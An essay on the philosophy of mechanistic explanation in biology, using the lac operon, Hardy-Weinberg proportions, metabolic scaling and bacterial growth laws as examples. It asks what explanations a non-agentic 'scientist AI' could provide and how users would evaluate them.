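# Mechanistic explanation in biology without equations, and whether a scientist AI could supply it

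## What a mechanistic explanation is

A mechanistic explanation accounts for a phenomenon by describing the parts that produce it, what those parts do, and how their arrangement in space and time affects the result. Most explanations in biology take this form. To explain why a muscle contracts or how a cell copies its DNA, a biologist describes particular tissues and molecules, usually in prose with a diagram. The biologist doesn't derive the answer from a general law, as an astronomer might derive the position of a planet.

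A scientist AI is an AI system intended to explain and predict, not to pursue goals. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the nonprofit LawZero are developing one design with that name. If biologists can explain well without compact laws, such a system could perhaps aim for the same kind of output, a description of parts and their activities that a trained person can read and try to refute. Whether it can, and how anyone would check an explanation without equations, depends on what a mechanistic explanation has to contain.

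### Explanation by law, and where it fails

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers of science used a different model, called covering-law (or deductive-nomological) explanation, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim gave its standard form in 1948. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, an explanation in this model is a deductive argument whose conclusion describes the phenomenon. All its premises must be true, and at least one must be a law of nature without which the conclusion would not follow. For example, one explains the position of Mars on some date by deducing it from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and an earlier position and velocity. Hempel held that such an argument gives understanding because it shows that we should have expected the event.

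On this view, an explanation is the same argument as a prediction, but given after the event instead of before it. Wesley Salmon's *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* (1989) collects the counterexamples that undermined this view.

A flagpole of height *h* stands on level ground, with the sun at an angle *θ* above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the shadow has length *s* = *h* / tan *θ*. This derivation is a fair explanation of the shadow's length. Rearranging the equation to *h* = *s* tan *θ* gives the pole's height from the shadow's length. This second derivation meets all of Hempel's conditions for an explanation, but hardly anyone would accept that it explains why the pole is that tall.

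In a related example, suppose it is a law that a storm follows whenever a barometer's reading drops sharply. The law and the reading together entail the storm, but the reading does not explain it, because the state of the atmosphere causes both. Salmon also describes sailors before Newton who could forecast the tides from the position and phase of the moon but had no explanation for them. Irrelevant facts can also entail an outcome without explaining it. No man who regularly takes contraceptive pills becomes pregnant, so the fact that John Jones takes them entails that he is not pregnant, even though the pills are not the reason.

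Salmon concluded that an explanation has to cite causes. Hempel's followers could not simply agree, since they had hoped to define causes in terms of laws. A later approach, which owes most to the philosopher James Woodward, is more practical. An intervention is a change that someone makes to one part of a system from outside, to see what else changes. Roughly, one thing causes another if an intervention on the first would change the second. Sawing a metre off the pole shortens its shadow, but shading the ground beyond the shadow's tip does not change the pole. Pushing the barometer's needle down by hand does not change the weather. Philosophers still argue over whether this is what causation consists in, but the test gives the right answers for the pole, the barometer and the pills.

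The sailors were right to link the tides to the moon, but to explain the tides they also needed to know how the moon affects the water. Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005), in *Explanation*, make the same point about biology, where scientists "explain why by explaining how". For example, a cell can make only so much ATP, the molecule in which cells store energy, for each unit of oxygen it consumes. This limit could be called a law, but it only describes what many instances of one phenomenon have in common, and a biologist wants to know why the limit holds. Their answer is that the main ATP-forming process occurs three times along the chain of reactions that ends in water.

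### What counts as a mechanism

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they are "productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Most later work starts from this definition. Entities are things such as a receptor or a stretch of DNA, and activities are what they do, such as binding, rotating or diffusing. The three philosophers insist that a description needs both. To explain how penicillin clears up pneumonia, for example, one has to say what the penicillin does. In a diagram such as A→B→C, the arrows stand for activities. If nobody can name the activity behind an arrow, the explanation has a gap there, whether a person or an AI drew the diagram.

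Bechtel and Abrahamsen instead define a mechanism as "a structure performing a function" by virtue of its parts, their operations and their organisation. They also worry that describing a mechanism as having a start and a finish leads people to think of it as a linear sequence, when a working part of an organism responds continuously to the larger system around it. In 2002, Woodward added that a mechanism must be modular, meaning that the rule governing each part can change without disturbing the rules governing the others.

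Philosophers later dropped all three extra conditions. Illari and Williamson (2011), in *What is a mechanism?*, looked for a characterisation that the rival camps could all accept, and the philosopher Stuart Glennan settled on a similar "minimal" definition: a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so as to be responsible for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), regularity was dropped because some mechanisms work only once or unreliably, function because some serve no purpose, and modularity because the parts of many real systems are only partly separable.

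The minimal definition seems to exclude some things, although some critics say it excludes nothing. A correlation is not a mechanism, and neither is a mere sequence in time, a jigsaw puzzle, a classification such as the periodic table, or a mathematical proof. But the definition leaves a lot to the user, who can read "part" or "responsible" strictly or loosely. Someone who wants to predict from an explanation will usually want to restore the requirement of regularity, since a mechanism that ran once gives little basis for prediction. Someone who wants to test an explanation piece by piece will want at least some modularity.

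### The lac operon, part by part

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* can live on the milk sugar lactose, but it makes the proteins for doing so in quantity only when lactose is available and glucose, which it uses first, is scarce. The mechanism behind this phenomenon centres on the lac operon, three neighbouring genes under shared control. In *The operon*, the English translation of a 1960 French note, Jacob, Perrin and colleagues (2005) distinguished structural genes, which determine what a protein is like, from regulatory genes, which govern whether the cell makes it. The enzyme RNA polymerase transcribes a gene, copying it into RNA as the first step towards a protein. It attaches to the DNA at a stretch called the promoter.

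| Part | What it is | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Repressor | A protein that the cell makes all the time, from the nearby gene *lacI* | Binds the operator and obstructs RNA polymerase |
| Operator | A short stretch of DNA between the promoter and the bulk of the genes | Provides the repressor's binding site |
| Inducer | Allolactose, a sugar that forms from lactose inside the cell | Binds the repressor and alters its shape, which loosens its hold on the operator |
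| Permease | A protein in the cell membrane, from the gene *lacY* | Carries lactose into the cell |
| Enzyme | Beta-galactosidase, from the gene *lacZ* | Splits lactose into glucose and galactose, and turns some of it into allolactose |
| Activator | A protein with two names, CAP and CRP, that works only with the small molecule cyclic AMP attached | Helps RNA polymerase bind the promoter |

A list of this kind is not yet an explanation, because it leaves out the organisation. Some of the organisation is spatial. The operator lies just past the promoter, so a repressor bound there blocks the polymerase. The same protein also binds loosely to DNA elsewhere on the chromosome, where it does not stop these genes. The three genes sit side by side and the polymerase copies them into one RNA molecule, so they switch on together.

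The rest of the explanation is how these parts depend on one another. Without lactose, the repressor stays on the operator and the genes are barely transcribed. When lactose enters, the enzyme converts some of it to allolactose, which makes the repressor release the operator, and transcription rises. *The impact of metabolism on the adaptation of organisms to environmental change* puts the difference between a free and a blocked operon at several hundredfold. The operon makes both the permease that lets lactose in and the enzyme that converts it, so this process can start only because repression is incomplete. A cell without lactose still makes a few molecules of each protein, enough to admit and convert the first lactose. Each new permease then admits more lactose, which leads to more permease.

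*Integration of transcriptional inputs at promoters of the arabinose catabolic pathway* describes two separate routes by which glucose acts. While the cell takes up glucose, its cyclic AMP stays low, so the activator remains inactive. A component of the glucose-uptake system also blocks the permease, so little inducer forms. According to *Understanding biochemistry*, the polymerase alone gives a low level of transcription, the activator raises it to a high level, and the repressor overrides both. High transcription therefore requires lactose to remove the repressor and low glucose to let the activator work.

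The remaining element is levels, which in the mechanistic literature are relations between a whole and its working parts, not differences in size as people often assume. One activity is at a lower level than another when it belongs to a part of the larger system and helps make up what that system does. The repressor's change of shape is a step in the switching of the operon, which is a step in the cell's move from glucose to lactose. One could continue down to the forces between atoms in the repressor, but molecular biologists seldom do. Every field takes some components as given, and Machamer and colleagues call reaching them "bottoming out". An explanation can therefore be sound without explaining those components.

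### Causal history and inner workings

The question "Why are these bacteria making beta-galactosidase?" has two good answers. One is that a technician moved them from glucose to lactose an hour ago. The other is the account of repressor, inducer and activator just given. Salmon called the first kind of explanation etiological, because it traces the causal history of an event, and the second kind constitutive, because it describes the causal structure within the event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a balloon expanding. The etiological explanation is that somebody heated it, and the constitutive explanation is that the molecules inside it moved faster and struck the wall harder.

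A historical explanation can be good without describing a mechanism. Smoking explains a case of lung cancer even if the speaker doesn't know what smoke does to a cell. But when someone asks for a mechanism and gets a history, or the reverse, the mismatch is easy to miss because the answer is true and on topic. Anyone who asks a scientist AI for an explanation therefore has to say which kind they want.

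### Five norms

For explanations by inner workings, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five norms that scientists apply in practice and that covering-law explanation captures poorly.

An explanation must do more than redescribe the phenomenon. Saying that a powder causes hallucinations because it has a hallucinogenic virtue is an old joke, but modern versions are harder to spot. "The operon is lactose-inducible" sounds like molecular biology but adds nothing to the observation that lactose switches the operon on. Even a perfectly accurate model can fail to explain. Suppose a computer model always predicted the correct enzyme level from the levels of lactose and glucose. Carl Craver and David Kaplan call this a phenomenal model because it covers a mechanism's inputs and outputs but leaves out the relevant causal structure between them. Under the covering-law view, it would be well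 on the way to an explanation, but a mechanist would consider it a very good statement of what needs explaining. The requirement to do more than redescribe is probably the norm that an AI system trained to predict would most easily fail.

The account should also be relevant, which means including what makes a difference and leaving out what does not. The third gene of the lac operon, *lacA*, encodes an enzyme called transacetylase. The cell transcribes *lacA* along with the other two genes but does not need the enzyme to use lactose, so an explanation of how the bacterium lives on lactose should leave it out. Covering-law explanation has no way to exclude the enzyme, or Mr Jones's pills.

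Correctness means that the account describes how the thing works, not just how it might. A cell could in principle respond to lactose without a repressor, if the sugar bound an activator and switched it on. This how-possibly account fits the observation that lactose makes the cell produce the enzyme. Interventions can distinguish it from the how-actually account. A cell whose repressor gene has been destroyed makes the enzyme even without lactose, which would be unexpected if the sugar worked only by switching on an activator. Interventions can also settle finer points. Mutants that lack beta-galactosidase make no permease when grown on lactose, but they do when given IPTG, an artificial inducer that needs no conversion. So lactose is not itself the inducer, and the enzyme's side reaction is a real step in the mechanism. A correct account can still simplify, and how much depends on its purpose.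 Hempel's requirement that every premise be true excluded the idealised models that scientists routinely use.

Completeness is likewise a matter of degree. An account that includes only the repressor explains why a cell makes no enzyme without lactose, but it is wrong about a cell with plenty of both lactose and glucose. The standard account also leaves out two operators that biologists found later. Early work missed them because damaging either one weakens repression only two- or threefold, although damaging both weakens it about seventyfold. These operators are needed to explain why repression is so tight, but not to explain when the operon is on.

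The last norm is intelligibility, which means that the explanation should produce understanding in people with the right background. A covering-law argument, by contrast, can be valid even if nobody understands it. Biologists are unlikely to publish an explanation they cannot follow, but a machine could produce one with four hundred interacting parts. That explanation could be correct, relevant and nearly complete, yet no biologist could hold it in mind or use it to work out what a new mutation would do.

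## Deciding whether a biological question calls for a law or a mechanism

If one line of algebra can answer a question, a description of four hundred interacting parts is a poor answer. Physicists can often derive such a line from general laws. If biology had such laws, someone questioning a scientist AI could often ask for the law instead of the mechanism. Many philosophers of biology think biology has none, and their reasons also help in judging how far to trust the formulas that biologists do use.

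### The case that biology has no laws of its own

In *Can Biology Be an Exact Science?* and again in a 1963 book, Smart reserved the word "law" for statements that hold everywhere in space and time and name no particular thing. If "mouse" in the statement "albino mice always breed true" means an animal with a certain ancestry on Earth, the statement contains a hidden proper name. If it means anything with a certain list of properties, the name disappears, but the statement is probably false, because a very big universe is likely to contain an albino creature that has all those properties but doesn't breed true.

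The weak step is the ban on laws that name particular things. Lange (1995), in *Are There Natural Laws Concerning Particular Biological Species?*, pointed out that the physicist Paul Dirac once conjectured that gravity weakens in proportion to the time since the Big Bang, which is a particular event. Dirac may have been wrong, but his conjecture wasn't illogical. The statement "all gold cubes are smaller than one cubic mile" names no particular thing, but if true, it is an accident rather than a law.

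Smart had a better argument, which doesn't depend on names. He argued that organisms are complicated and idiosyncratic, like radio sets. Turning the left-hand knob on a certain make of radio may usually produce a squeak, but not if a connection is loose or two wires were swapped at the factory. Nobody looks for laws of radio sets. Engineers explain what a set does from physics and a wiring diagram, and Smart thought biologists explain what an organism does in a similar way, from physics and chemistry plus natural history. He added that biologists are usually surer of the physics and chemistry than of the wiring. If so, they usually lack a mechanism rather than a law.

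In *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis*, Beatty (1995) made the argument that most later philosophers have responded to. He claimed that every generalisation about the living world falls into one of two groups. Some belong to mathematics, physics or chemistry, or follow from these plus initial conditions. The rest are distinctively biological and describe outcomes of evolution that could have been otherwise. Because a law has to be more than contingently true, he concluded that there are no laws of biology.

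Beatty illustrates the division with the Krebs cycle, a series of eight reactions by which cells get energy from food. Chemistry determines how certain substances react when certain enzymes are present, but organisms that use oxygen have the genes for those enzymes because of their evolutionary history. Some of these organisms bypass two of the steps.

He described two ways such a generalisation can fail. The conditions that favoured a trait may change, making the trait rare. More seriously, evolution can produce different results from the same starting point under the same selection pressures, because mutations arise at random and several designs may do the same job. According to Bergmann's rule, for example, warm-blooded animals in colder climates tend to be larger than others of their species, because a large body has less surface per unit of volume and so loses heat more slowly. But thicker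 fur and burrowing also keep an animal warm, and biologists explain many exceptions to the rule this way.

One reply is to write the conditions into the law. Sober (1997), in *Two Outbreaks of Lawlessness in Recent Philosophy of Biology*, argued that if some set of historical conditions *I* caused a generalisation to become true, then the statement "if *I*, the generalisation will hold thereafter" may not be contingent on anything. Beatty had considered two versions. The first specifies the circumstances in which selection favours a trait, but a different trait might evolve in the same circumstances. The second specifies the genes and every reaction that leads from them to the trait. Beatty accepted that this might give a law, but he called it a law of chemistry.

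That last answer depends heavily on what "distinctively biological" means. Sober noted that if mathematical truths don't count as biology, biologists stop doing biology whenever they build a mathematical model. Beatty also conceded that contingency comes in degrees. The genetic code may have begun as an accident, but it hardly ever changes now because a change would alter so many proteins at once. Even so, most generalisations about organisms rest on conditions that evolution set up and could undo, and this is the part of the thesis that matters in practice.

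### What can stand in for a law

If contingency comes in degrees, perhaps lawhood does too. Mitchell (1997), in *Pragmatic Laws*, observed that even Fourier's law of heat conduction depends on the universe not having reached a uniform temperature. That condition has held since very early in the universe's history and is unlikely to change, so people leave it unstated. Biological generalisations differ from Fourier's law only in degree, in that they depend on more conditions and those conditions are less secure.

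Mitchell therefore judges a generalisation by how well it serves the purposes for which people want laws. The two most important factors are how stable the underlying conditions are and how strongly they determine the result, from giving it a low probability to making it certain. The standard also varies with the task. A crude relation between a chemical and the death of an insect may be enough to kill pests, but someone trying to make bees more fertile may need the detailed mechanism.

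Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, agreed that the old division between laws and accidents is too crude, but argued that stability is the wrong replacement. Few generalisations are more stable than the one that every region of space contains background radiation at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, yet it doesn't explain why any particular region has that temperature. The regions match because of a shared cause in the early universe, and warming the radiation in one would not change the radiation in another.

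According to Woodward, a generalisation can explain only if it is invariant, meaning that it continues to hold under at least some interventions on the things it relates. His example is a spring. Within limits, the force the spring exerts is proportional to how far it is stretched. If it is stretched too far, the rule fails and the spring may break, and other springs follow other rules. The rule still explains the force that this spring exerts at a given extension within those limits, although a rule that held under a wider range of interventions would explain it more deeply.

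On this view, it doesn't much matter whether biology has laws. A generalisation can have exceptions and owe its truth to evolution, and still explain what happens in a population where it is invariant. I think this is right as an account of explanation, but it doesn't cover whether a relation holds in other populations, which users often want to know. Invariance in mice doesn't imply that the same relation holds in humans. That depends on whether the conditions behind it are also present in humans, which is closer to Mitchell's question about stability.

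### Do mechanisms depend on laws anyway?

Leuridan (2010), in *Can Mechanisms Really Replace Laws of Nature?*, adopted Mitchell's looser notion of a law and argued that mechanisms depend on laws in this sense. A mechanism can do something reliably only if both the whole and its parts behave regularly. A lac repressor that bound the operator at random could not control anything. An adequate model of a mechanism must therefore include generalisations about the parts. Leuridan claimed that laws do not depend on mechanisms in the same way, because some regularities may have no underlying mechanism, and scientists can establish a generalisation without knowing what mechanism is responsible.

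Craver and Kaiser (2013), in *Mechanisms and Laws*, replied that the first claim is true only by definition, because Leuridan considers only mechanisms that he has already defined as stable. Other mechanisms run only once, such as the chain of events that first brought AIDS to South Korea. Some run often but usually fail, such as the release of neurotransmitter from a nerve cell, which works perhaps one time in ten. They also doubted that a randomised drug trial, Leuridan's example, establishes a generalisation without knowledge of mechanisms. Trial designers give the control group a placebo because they know something about the placebo effect, and they have to know which factors could bias their randomisation. For example, a survey of homelessness that picks people at random by street address will miss people who have no address.

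Some of this dispute is about words. Craver and Kaiser insist that no mechanist ever denied that biologists need generalisations. Andersen likewise argues in *Mechanisms, Laws, and Regularities* that mechanisms are an alternative to laws but not to regularities. But Leuridan's point still holds in practice for someone who wants predictions.

Craver and Kaiser are more persuasive about extrapolation. A stable regularity is one that holds widely, but knowing this doesn't help a researcher decide whether it will hold in the next species. Knowing the mechanism does help, because the researcher can look for the same mechanism there. They recommend the philosopher Daniel Steel's method, in which a researcher works out the mechanism in a model organism, then compares it with the target organism at the stages where the two are most likely to differ. If earlier stages can affect the outcome only through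 one later stage, and the two organisms match at that stage, the researcher may be able to ignore differences upstream.

Laws and mechanisms can also appear in the same explanation. Many biological generalisations hold only *ceteris paribus*, or "other things being equal". Cartwright, Pemberton and Wieten argue in *Mechanisms, laws and explanation* that these generalisations hold because a mechanism is in place and working properly. We explain such a generalisation by describing the mechanism's parts and their arrangement, and applying the principles that govern them. Newton's explanation of why planets move in ellipses is both a mechanistic and a covering-law explanation. It describes two bodies with certain masses, a certain distance apart, and derives the orbit from the laws of motion and gravity. In biology, "other things being equal, lactose switches on the lac operon" is a fair rule,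 and we know from the mechanism that glucose must be scarce and the permease must work.

People can use rules like this without knowing the mechanism. Cartwright, Pemberton and Wieten (2018), in *Mechanisms, ceteris paribus laws and covering-law explanation*, give the example that pressing a toilet's lever flushes the cistern. Most users couldn't describe the inside, but they have learned markers that identify this sort of system and cautions about what would stop it working. The risk is that a new system may have the familiar markers but a different mechanism.

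### Hardy-Weinberg proportions

The best-known candidate for a biological law concerns a gene with two versions, or alleles, *A* and *a*, whose frequencies *p* and *q* add up to 1. After one generation of random mating, the genotypes *AA*, *Aa* and *aa* occur in the proportions *p*², 2*pq* and *q*².

Suppose a population has 600 *AA* animals, 200 *Aa* and 200 *aa*. They carry 2,000 copies of the gene, of which 1,400 are *A*, so *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.3. If they mate at random, the expected proportions among their offspring are 0.49 *AA*, 0.42 *Aa* and 0.09 *aa*. The frequency of *A* is still 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.7, so the next generation has the same proportions.

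The step from *p* and *q* to the three proportions is mathematics, the expansion of (*p* + *q*)², so no observation could refute it. Whether a real population meets the assumptions is an empirical question. Mating must be random with respect to this gene, the population must be large, and selection, mutation and migration must be negligible. Each *Aa* parent must also put *A* into half of its sperm or eggs, which is Mendel's law of segregation.

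Some genes break Mendel's law. If *Aa* parents in the example put *a* into 90% of their sperm or eggs, which biologists call meiotic drive, the frequency of *a* would rise from 0.30 to 0.20 + (0.20 × 0.9) = 0.38 in one generation. Unless something opposed it, *a* would eventually replace *A*. Beatty is right that the law's condition, fair segregation, is itself a product of evolution, and Sober is right that the conditional statement, "if segregation is fair and mating is random, these proportions follow", is true regardless.

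Woodward uses the same model to show how a generalisation with exceptions can explain. Suppose *aa* animals have lower fitness than the others by a fraction *s*. With fair segregation, the frequency of *a* changes in one generation by

Δ*q* = −*spq*² / (1 − *sq*²).

With *s* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.3, the frequency falls by about 0.033, or 11% of its value. With *q* = 0.03, it falls by 0.0004, or about 1.5%. Harmful recessive alleles persist because, once they are rare, nearly all the copies are in *Aa* animals, which selection does not act against. This explanation requires segregation to remain fair as *q* changes in this population, but not in other populations, such as those with meiotic drive.

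The proportions are also useful when nobody wants an explanation. A geneticist can use them to work out how many people carry one copy of the allele for a recessive disease, without knowing what the gene does. If the disease affects one birth in 2,500, then *q*² = 1/2,500 and *q* = 1/50. The share of carriers is 2*pq*, or about one in 25.

### Metabolic rate and body mass

Larger animals use more energy at rest, but less per kilogram. Biologists usually describe the relation with a power law, *B* = *B*₀*M*ᵇ, where *B* is metabolic rate, *M* is body mass, and *B*₀ and *b* are constants fitted to data. They have argued about the exponent *b* for more than a century.

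In the nineteenth century Max Rubner proposed that animals' energy use scales with body mass to the power 2/3, reasoning that animals lose heat through their surface and that surface area grows as the two-thirds power of volume. In 1932 Max Kleiber compared birds and mammals up to the size of cattle and found an exponent close to 3/4. A 300 kg animal weighs 10,000 times as much as a 30 g mouse. It should use 1,000 times as much energy if the exponent is 3/4, but only about 464 times as much if it is 2/3.

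In 1997 Geoffrey West, James Brown and Brian Enquist derived the 3/4 exponent from a model of how blood vessels branch to fill the body, which seemed to turn Kleiber's pattern into something like a law. Later measurements have fit it less well. White and Seymour analysed 619 mammal species in 2003, allowing for differences in body temperature and digestion, and found an exponent of about 2/3. In 2010 Kolokotrones and colleagues found that the mammal data follow a curve even on logarithmic axes, so no single exponent fits. DeLong and colleagues reported in the same year that metabolic rate rises more than proportionally with mass in bacteria, roughly proportionally in single-celled organisms with a nucleus, and less than proportionally only in animals.

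The relation also predicts the effects of interventions badly. Fattening a dog by a third increases its mass, but fat uses far less energy per kilogram than liver or brain, so the curve fitted across species is a poor guide to the dog's new metabolic rate. Other ways of gaining mass would have different effects. The formula is still a reasonable way to estimate an unstudied mammal's metabolic rate from its weight, but it is much weaker as a claim about how changing an animal's mass affects that rate. Even a precise exponent would not settle whether heat loss, blood supply or something else is responsible for the relation.

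### Ribosomes and bacterial growth

Ribosomes are the structures in a cell that make protein. In *Interdependence of Cell Growth and Gene Expression* (2010), Matthew Scott and colleagues measured how the ribosome content of *E. coli* varies with its growth rate. Their measure of ribosome content, *r*, was the ratio of RNA to protein, since most of a bacterium's RNA is in its ribosomes. When they changed the growth rate λ by giving the cells better or worse food, the points fell on a rising straight line:

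*r* = *r*₀ + λ/κₜ.

Here *r*₀ is the ribosome content at zero growth, and κₜ reflects how fast ribosomes work. As with Hardy-Weinberg, part of this relation is arithmetic. A steadily growing cell has to make protein at a rate equal to λ times the protein it already has. If each additional ribosome works at a constant speed, which is an empirical question, then ribosome content rises linearly with growth rate.

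The researchers then slowed growth in another way, with an antibiotic that blocks ribosomes. This time ribosome content went up as growth went down, along a second line:

*r* = *r*ₘₐₓ − λ/κₙ,

where κₙ reflects the quality of the food. So there is no single answer to the question of what happens to ribosome content when growth slows. It depends on what slowed the growth. A model trained only on cells with different foods would learn a strong correlation and predict the wrong direction for the antibiotic.

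Taken together, the two lines do support predictions about interventions. Setting them equal gives

λ = (*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*₀) κₜκₙ / (κₜ + κₙ).

With illustrative values of *r*₀ = 0.09, *r*ₘₐₓ = 0.59, and both κₜ and κₙ equal to 4.5 per hour, the growth rate is about 1.13 per hour and the ribosome content is 0.34. If an antibiotic halves κₜ, growth falls by only a third, to 0.75 per hour, because the ribosome content rises to 0.42 and partly compensates. Scott and colleagues also made cells produce a useless protein. Growth fell linearly as the protein's share of all protein in the cell increased, and would reach zero at a share of roughly half.

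They presented these relations as usable before anyone had worked out the regulatory circuits. Later work has filled in some of the mechanism and found limits. In 2016 Dai and colleagues showed that ribosomes in very slowly growing *E. coli* work at about half their top speed and that many are inactive, so the assumption of constant speed fails there. Wu and colleagues reported in 2022 that the level of ppGpp, a small signalling molecule, follows the speed at which ribosomes work. Because ppGpp suppresses the production of new ribosomes, this links growth conditions to ribosome content. In 2021 Müller and colleagues found that the archaeon *Methanococcus maripaludis* keeps about the same number of ribosomes over a wide range of growth rates and changes their activity instead. Beatty's argument would lead one to expect alternative solutions of this kind.

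### Choosing what to ask for

The three cases suggest some tests to apply before asking a scientist AI for a formula or a mechanism, or before accepting one.

The first step is to settle exactly what needs explaining. Ross's *Explanation in Biology* gives the example of asking why a guinea pig has a spotted trunk. This could mean why the trunk is spotted and not a solid colour, why the trunk has spots and the legs don't, or why this animal has spots and another doesn't, and these questions may have different answers. It also helps to decide whether the question is about a quantity or about how something works. "How much", "how many" and "how fast" usually call for a formula and "how does it do that" for a mechanism, while "why" could call for either.

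If the answer is a formula, the user should check whether it still holds after an intervention. Fitting a lot of data isn't enough, as the ribosome measurements show. The user should ask which variable somebody changed, how, and over what range. A formula that nobody has tested this way may still be good for estimating an unknown value in an undisturbed system, but it is a risky guide to what a drug or a mutation will do.

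Whether the relation holds across lineages matters only if someone intends to apply it to other lineages. A formula for one strain of *E. coli* can be good enough for that strain. To apply it to another species, researchers need either to measure the relation again or to have evidence that the mechanism behind it is the same.

A final test is whether having the exact formula would answer the original question. If it would not, the formula was the wrong thing to ask for. A physiologist who knew that the metabolic exponent was 0.75 to ten decimal places would still not know why it had that value.

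| Question | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| How many people carry one copy of a recessive disease allele? | Hardy-Weinberg proportions, with a check that mating is close to random |
| Why does having two copies make someone ill? | A mechanism |
| Roughly how much energy does an unstudied 5 kg mammal use at rest? | A scaling relation fitted to similar mammals, with its margin of error |
| How much will a useless protein slow the growth of *E. coli*? | The growth laws, within the conditions that people have tested |
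| How does a starved *E. coli* cell come to make fewer ribosomes? | A mechanism |
| Will an unstudied microbe also make fewer ribosomes when starved? | New measurements, or a comparison of the two mechanisms |

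## Choosing the kind of causal account and how much detail to give

How a starved *E. coli* cell comes to make fewer ribosomes is a question about mechanism, but it has more than one good answer. A short answer is a chain of arrows from scarce food to the signalling molecule ppGpp to fewer ribosomes. A longer one describes where ppGpp binds to RNA polymerase and how this changes what the polymerase does at particular promoters. Anyone who asks a scientist AI this question has to decide which kind of causal account to request and how much detail it should include.

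### Mechanisms, pathways and cascades

In *Causal concepts in biology*, the philosopher Lauren Ross describes a pathway as a fixed sequence of steps along which something flows. For example, cells break down glucose by glycolysis. Glucose becomes glucose-6-phosphate, then fructose-6-phosphate, then fructose-1,6-bisphosphate, and eventually pyruvate. A diagram of this pathway usually leaves out the enzymes that carry out the steps, just as a road map leaves out traffic lights.

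Ross uses "mechanism" more strictly than most philosophers. For her, an account of a mechanism breaks a system into its parts, gives a lot of detail, and uses verbs such as "bind" and "splice" to say how one thing affects another. Biochemists say they have known the whole glycolytic pathway since the 1930s, but according to a standard textbook, they probably don't completely understand the mechanism of any enzyme.

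In *Cascade versus Mechanism*, Ross says a cascade has a trigger, a series of steps that each amplify the effect, and a tendency to run to completion once started. Her main example is blood clotting. A torn blood vessel activates a little of one enzyme, which activates more of a second, and so on. The gains multiply, so six tenfold steps would give a millionfold increase. Macfarlane, who proposed this model in 1964, estimated a gain of about that size. The model explained how a tiny injury could produce a large clot, and why a shortage of any one of several enzymes could cause a clotting disorder.

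Describing clotting as a cascade makes it easy to forget what stops it, such as antithrombin, a blood protein that inactivates clotting enzymes and helps keep a clot from spreading. The cascade can also differ from what happens in the body. A protein called factor XII starts one branch of it in a test tube, but people born without factor XII don't bleed abnormally.

| Form | What it provides | What it usually leaves out |
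|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | The parts, what each one does, and how their arrangement matters | Connections to the rest of the organism |
| Pathway | The order of the steps, and what can lead to what | How each step works and what controls its speed |
| Cascade | The trigger, and how the effect grows | Whatever limits or stops the process |

### Is a pathway a kind of mechanism?

Some mechanists regard a pathway as an unfinished mechanism that biologists will fill in later. Ross disagrees, because a pathway is enough to answer some questions. In San Francisco Bay, one species of predatory fish contains a lot of selenium, which is toxic in large amounts, and others contain little. The first species eats clams that are rich in selenium, while the others eat crustaceans that are not. The food web explains the difference. Changing the fishes' diets would change which of them accumulate selenium,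 but changing how a fish digests a clam would not, so details of digestion would add nothing to the explanation.

This is convincing for the question about the fish. But someone might also ask why the clams contain more selenium than the crustaceans. Stewart and colleagues, whose 2004 study Ross uses, found that the clams lose selenium up to ten times more slowly, and a food-web diagram leaves out this kind of information.

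In *On Mechanisms, Pathways, and their Models*, Glennan (2025) replies that Ross confuses causal structures with people's models of them. Protein synthesis is no more or less detailed than the circulation of the blood, although a textbook may describe one in more detail than the other. Detail and an emphasis on force or motion are therefore features of descriptions and can't distinguish kinds of causal structure. Glennan also rejects the idea that a mechanism must lie inside a system whose behaviour it explains, because riverbank erosion has a mechanism but isn't the behaviour of any one system.

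He adds that biologists use "pathway" for two things. One is a network of routes, such as blood vessels, which exists whether or not anything is moving along it. Such a network is not a mechanism, because a mechanism requires activity. The other is a process with steps in time, such as the conversion of cholesterol into steroid hormones, which counts as a mechanism under Glennan's minimal definition. He also counts cascades as mechanisms, with a distinctive kind of organisation.

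Ross had anticipated this kind of reply. She argued that if "mechanism" covers every causal structure, we learn only that something has causes when we call it a mechanism. Glennan answers that his definition excludes some things, such as road networks, and that biologists use the word too variously for a narrow definition to fit. He seems right that detail belongs to descriptions. But Ross's worry matters to anyone requesting an explanation, because such a broad word is a poor way to specify what they want. Under Glennan's definition, three arrows could be an acceptable answer to a request for "the mechanism".

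The remedy is to say what difference needs explaining and what information should accompany each arrow. In Glennan's example, a chain of contacts leading back to the first case explains how a patient caught a virus. But explaining why someone else with the same exposure stayed well would require details about the virus, the two people and how transmission works.

A pathway diagram may show what happened or only what could happen. Metabolic pathway databases chart the reactions available to a cell, and a particular cell may not be using all of them. If a scientist AI returns a route from such a database, it still needs evidence that the cell took that route.

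### What diagrams do that sentences don't

Bechtel and Abrahamsen argued in 2005 that diagrams suit mechanisms because sentences come one after another, while the parts of a mechanism often work at the same time. A diagram of the lac operon can show both effects of glucose at once, along with the permease feedback loop, whereas a written account has to describe the two effects in turn. The diagram's layout can show where things are in the cell or simply group related operations.

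The same two philosophers studied research on circadian rhythms, the roughly daily cycles of living things, in *Diagrams as Tools for Scientific Reasoning* (2015). They found that biologists use diagrams to reason as well as to communicate. Some diagrams show the phenomenon, such as when an animal is active on successive days, and make patterns easy to see. Others show the proposed parts and operations, and researchers use these to work out whether the parts could produce the phenomenon and which experiment to do next.

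Levy and Bechtel (2016) point out in *Towards Mechanism 2.0* that an ordinary flow diagram also leaves things out. It shows which parts act on which, but usually not how the parts change or whether the connections change. Cyanobacteria, for example, keep time with three proteins, KaiA, KaiB and KaiC. For part of the day, KaiA binds to KaiC and promotes the addition of phosphate groups to it. Later, KaiB binds to KaiC and KaiA moves to KaiB, after which KaiC loses its phosphates. No single set of arrows is right for the whole day, so researchers often draw a separate diagram for each stage.

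Amounts are also hard to see in a flow diagram. Regulatory molecules bind DNA to some extent all the time, and whether a genetic switch such as the lac operon flips depends on their relative concentrations. Anyone using a diagram to predict what a cell will do should therefore check whether the outcome depends on quantities the diagram doesn't show.

### Are more details better?

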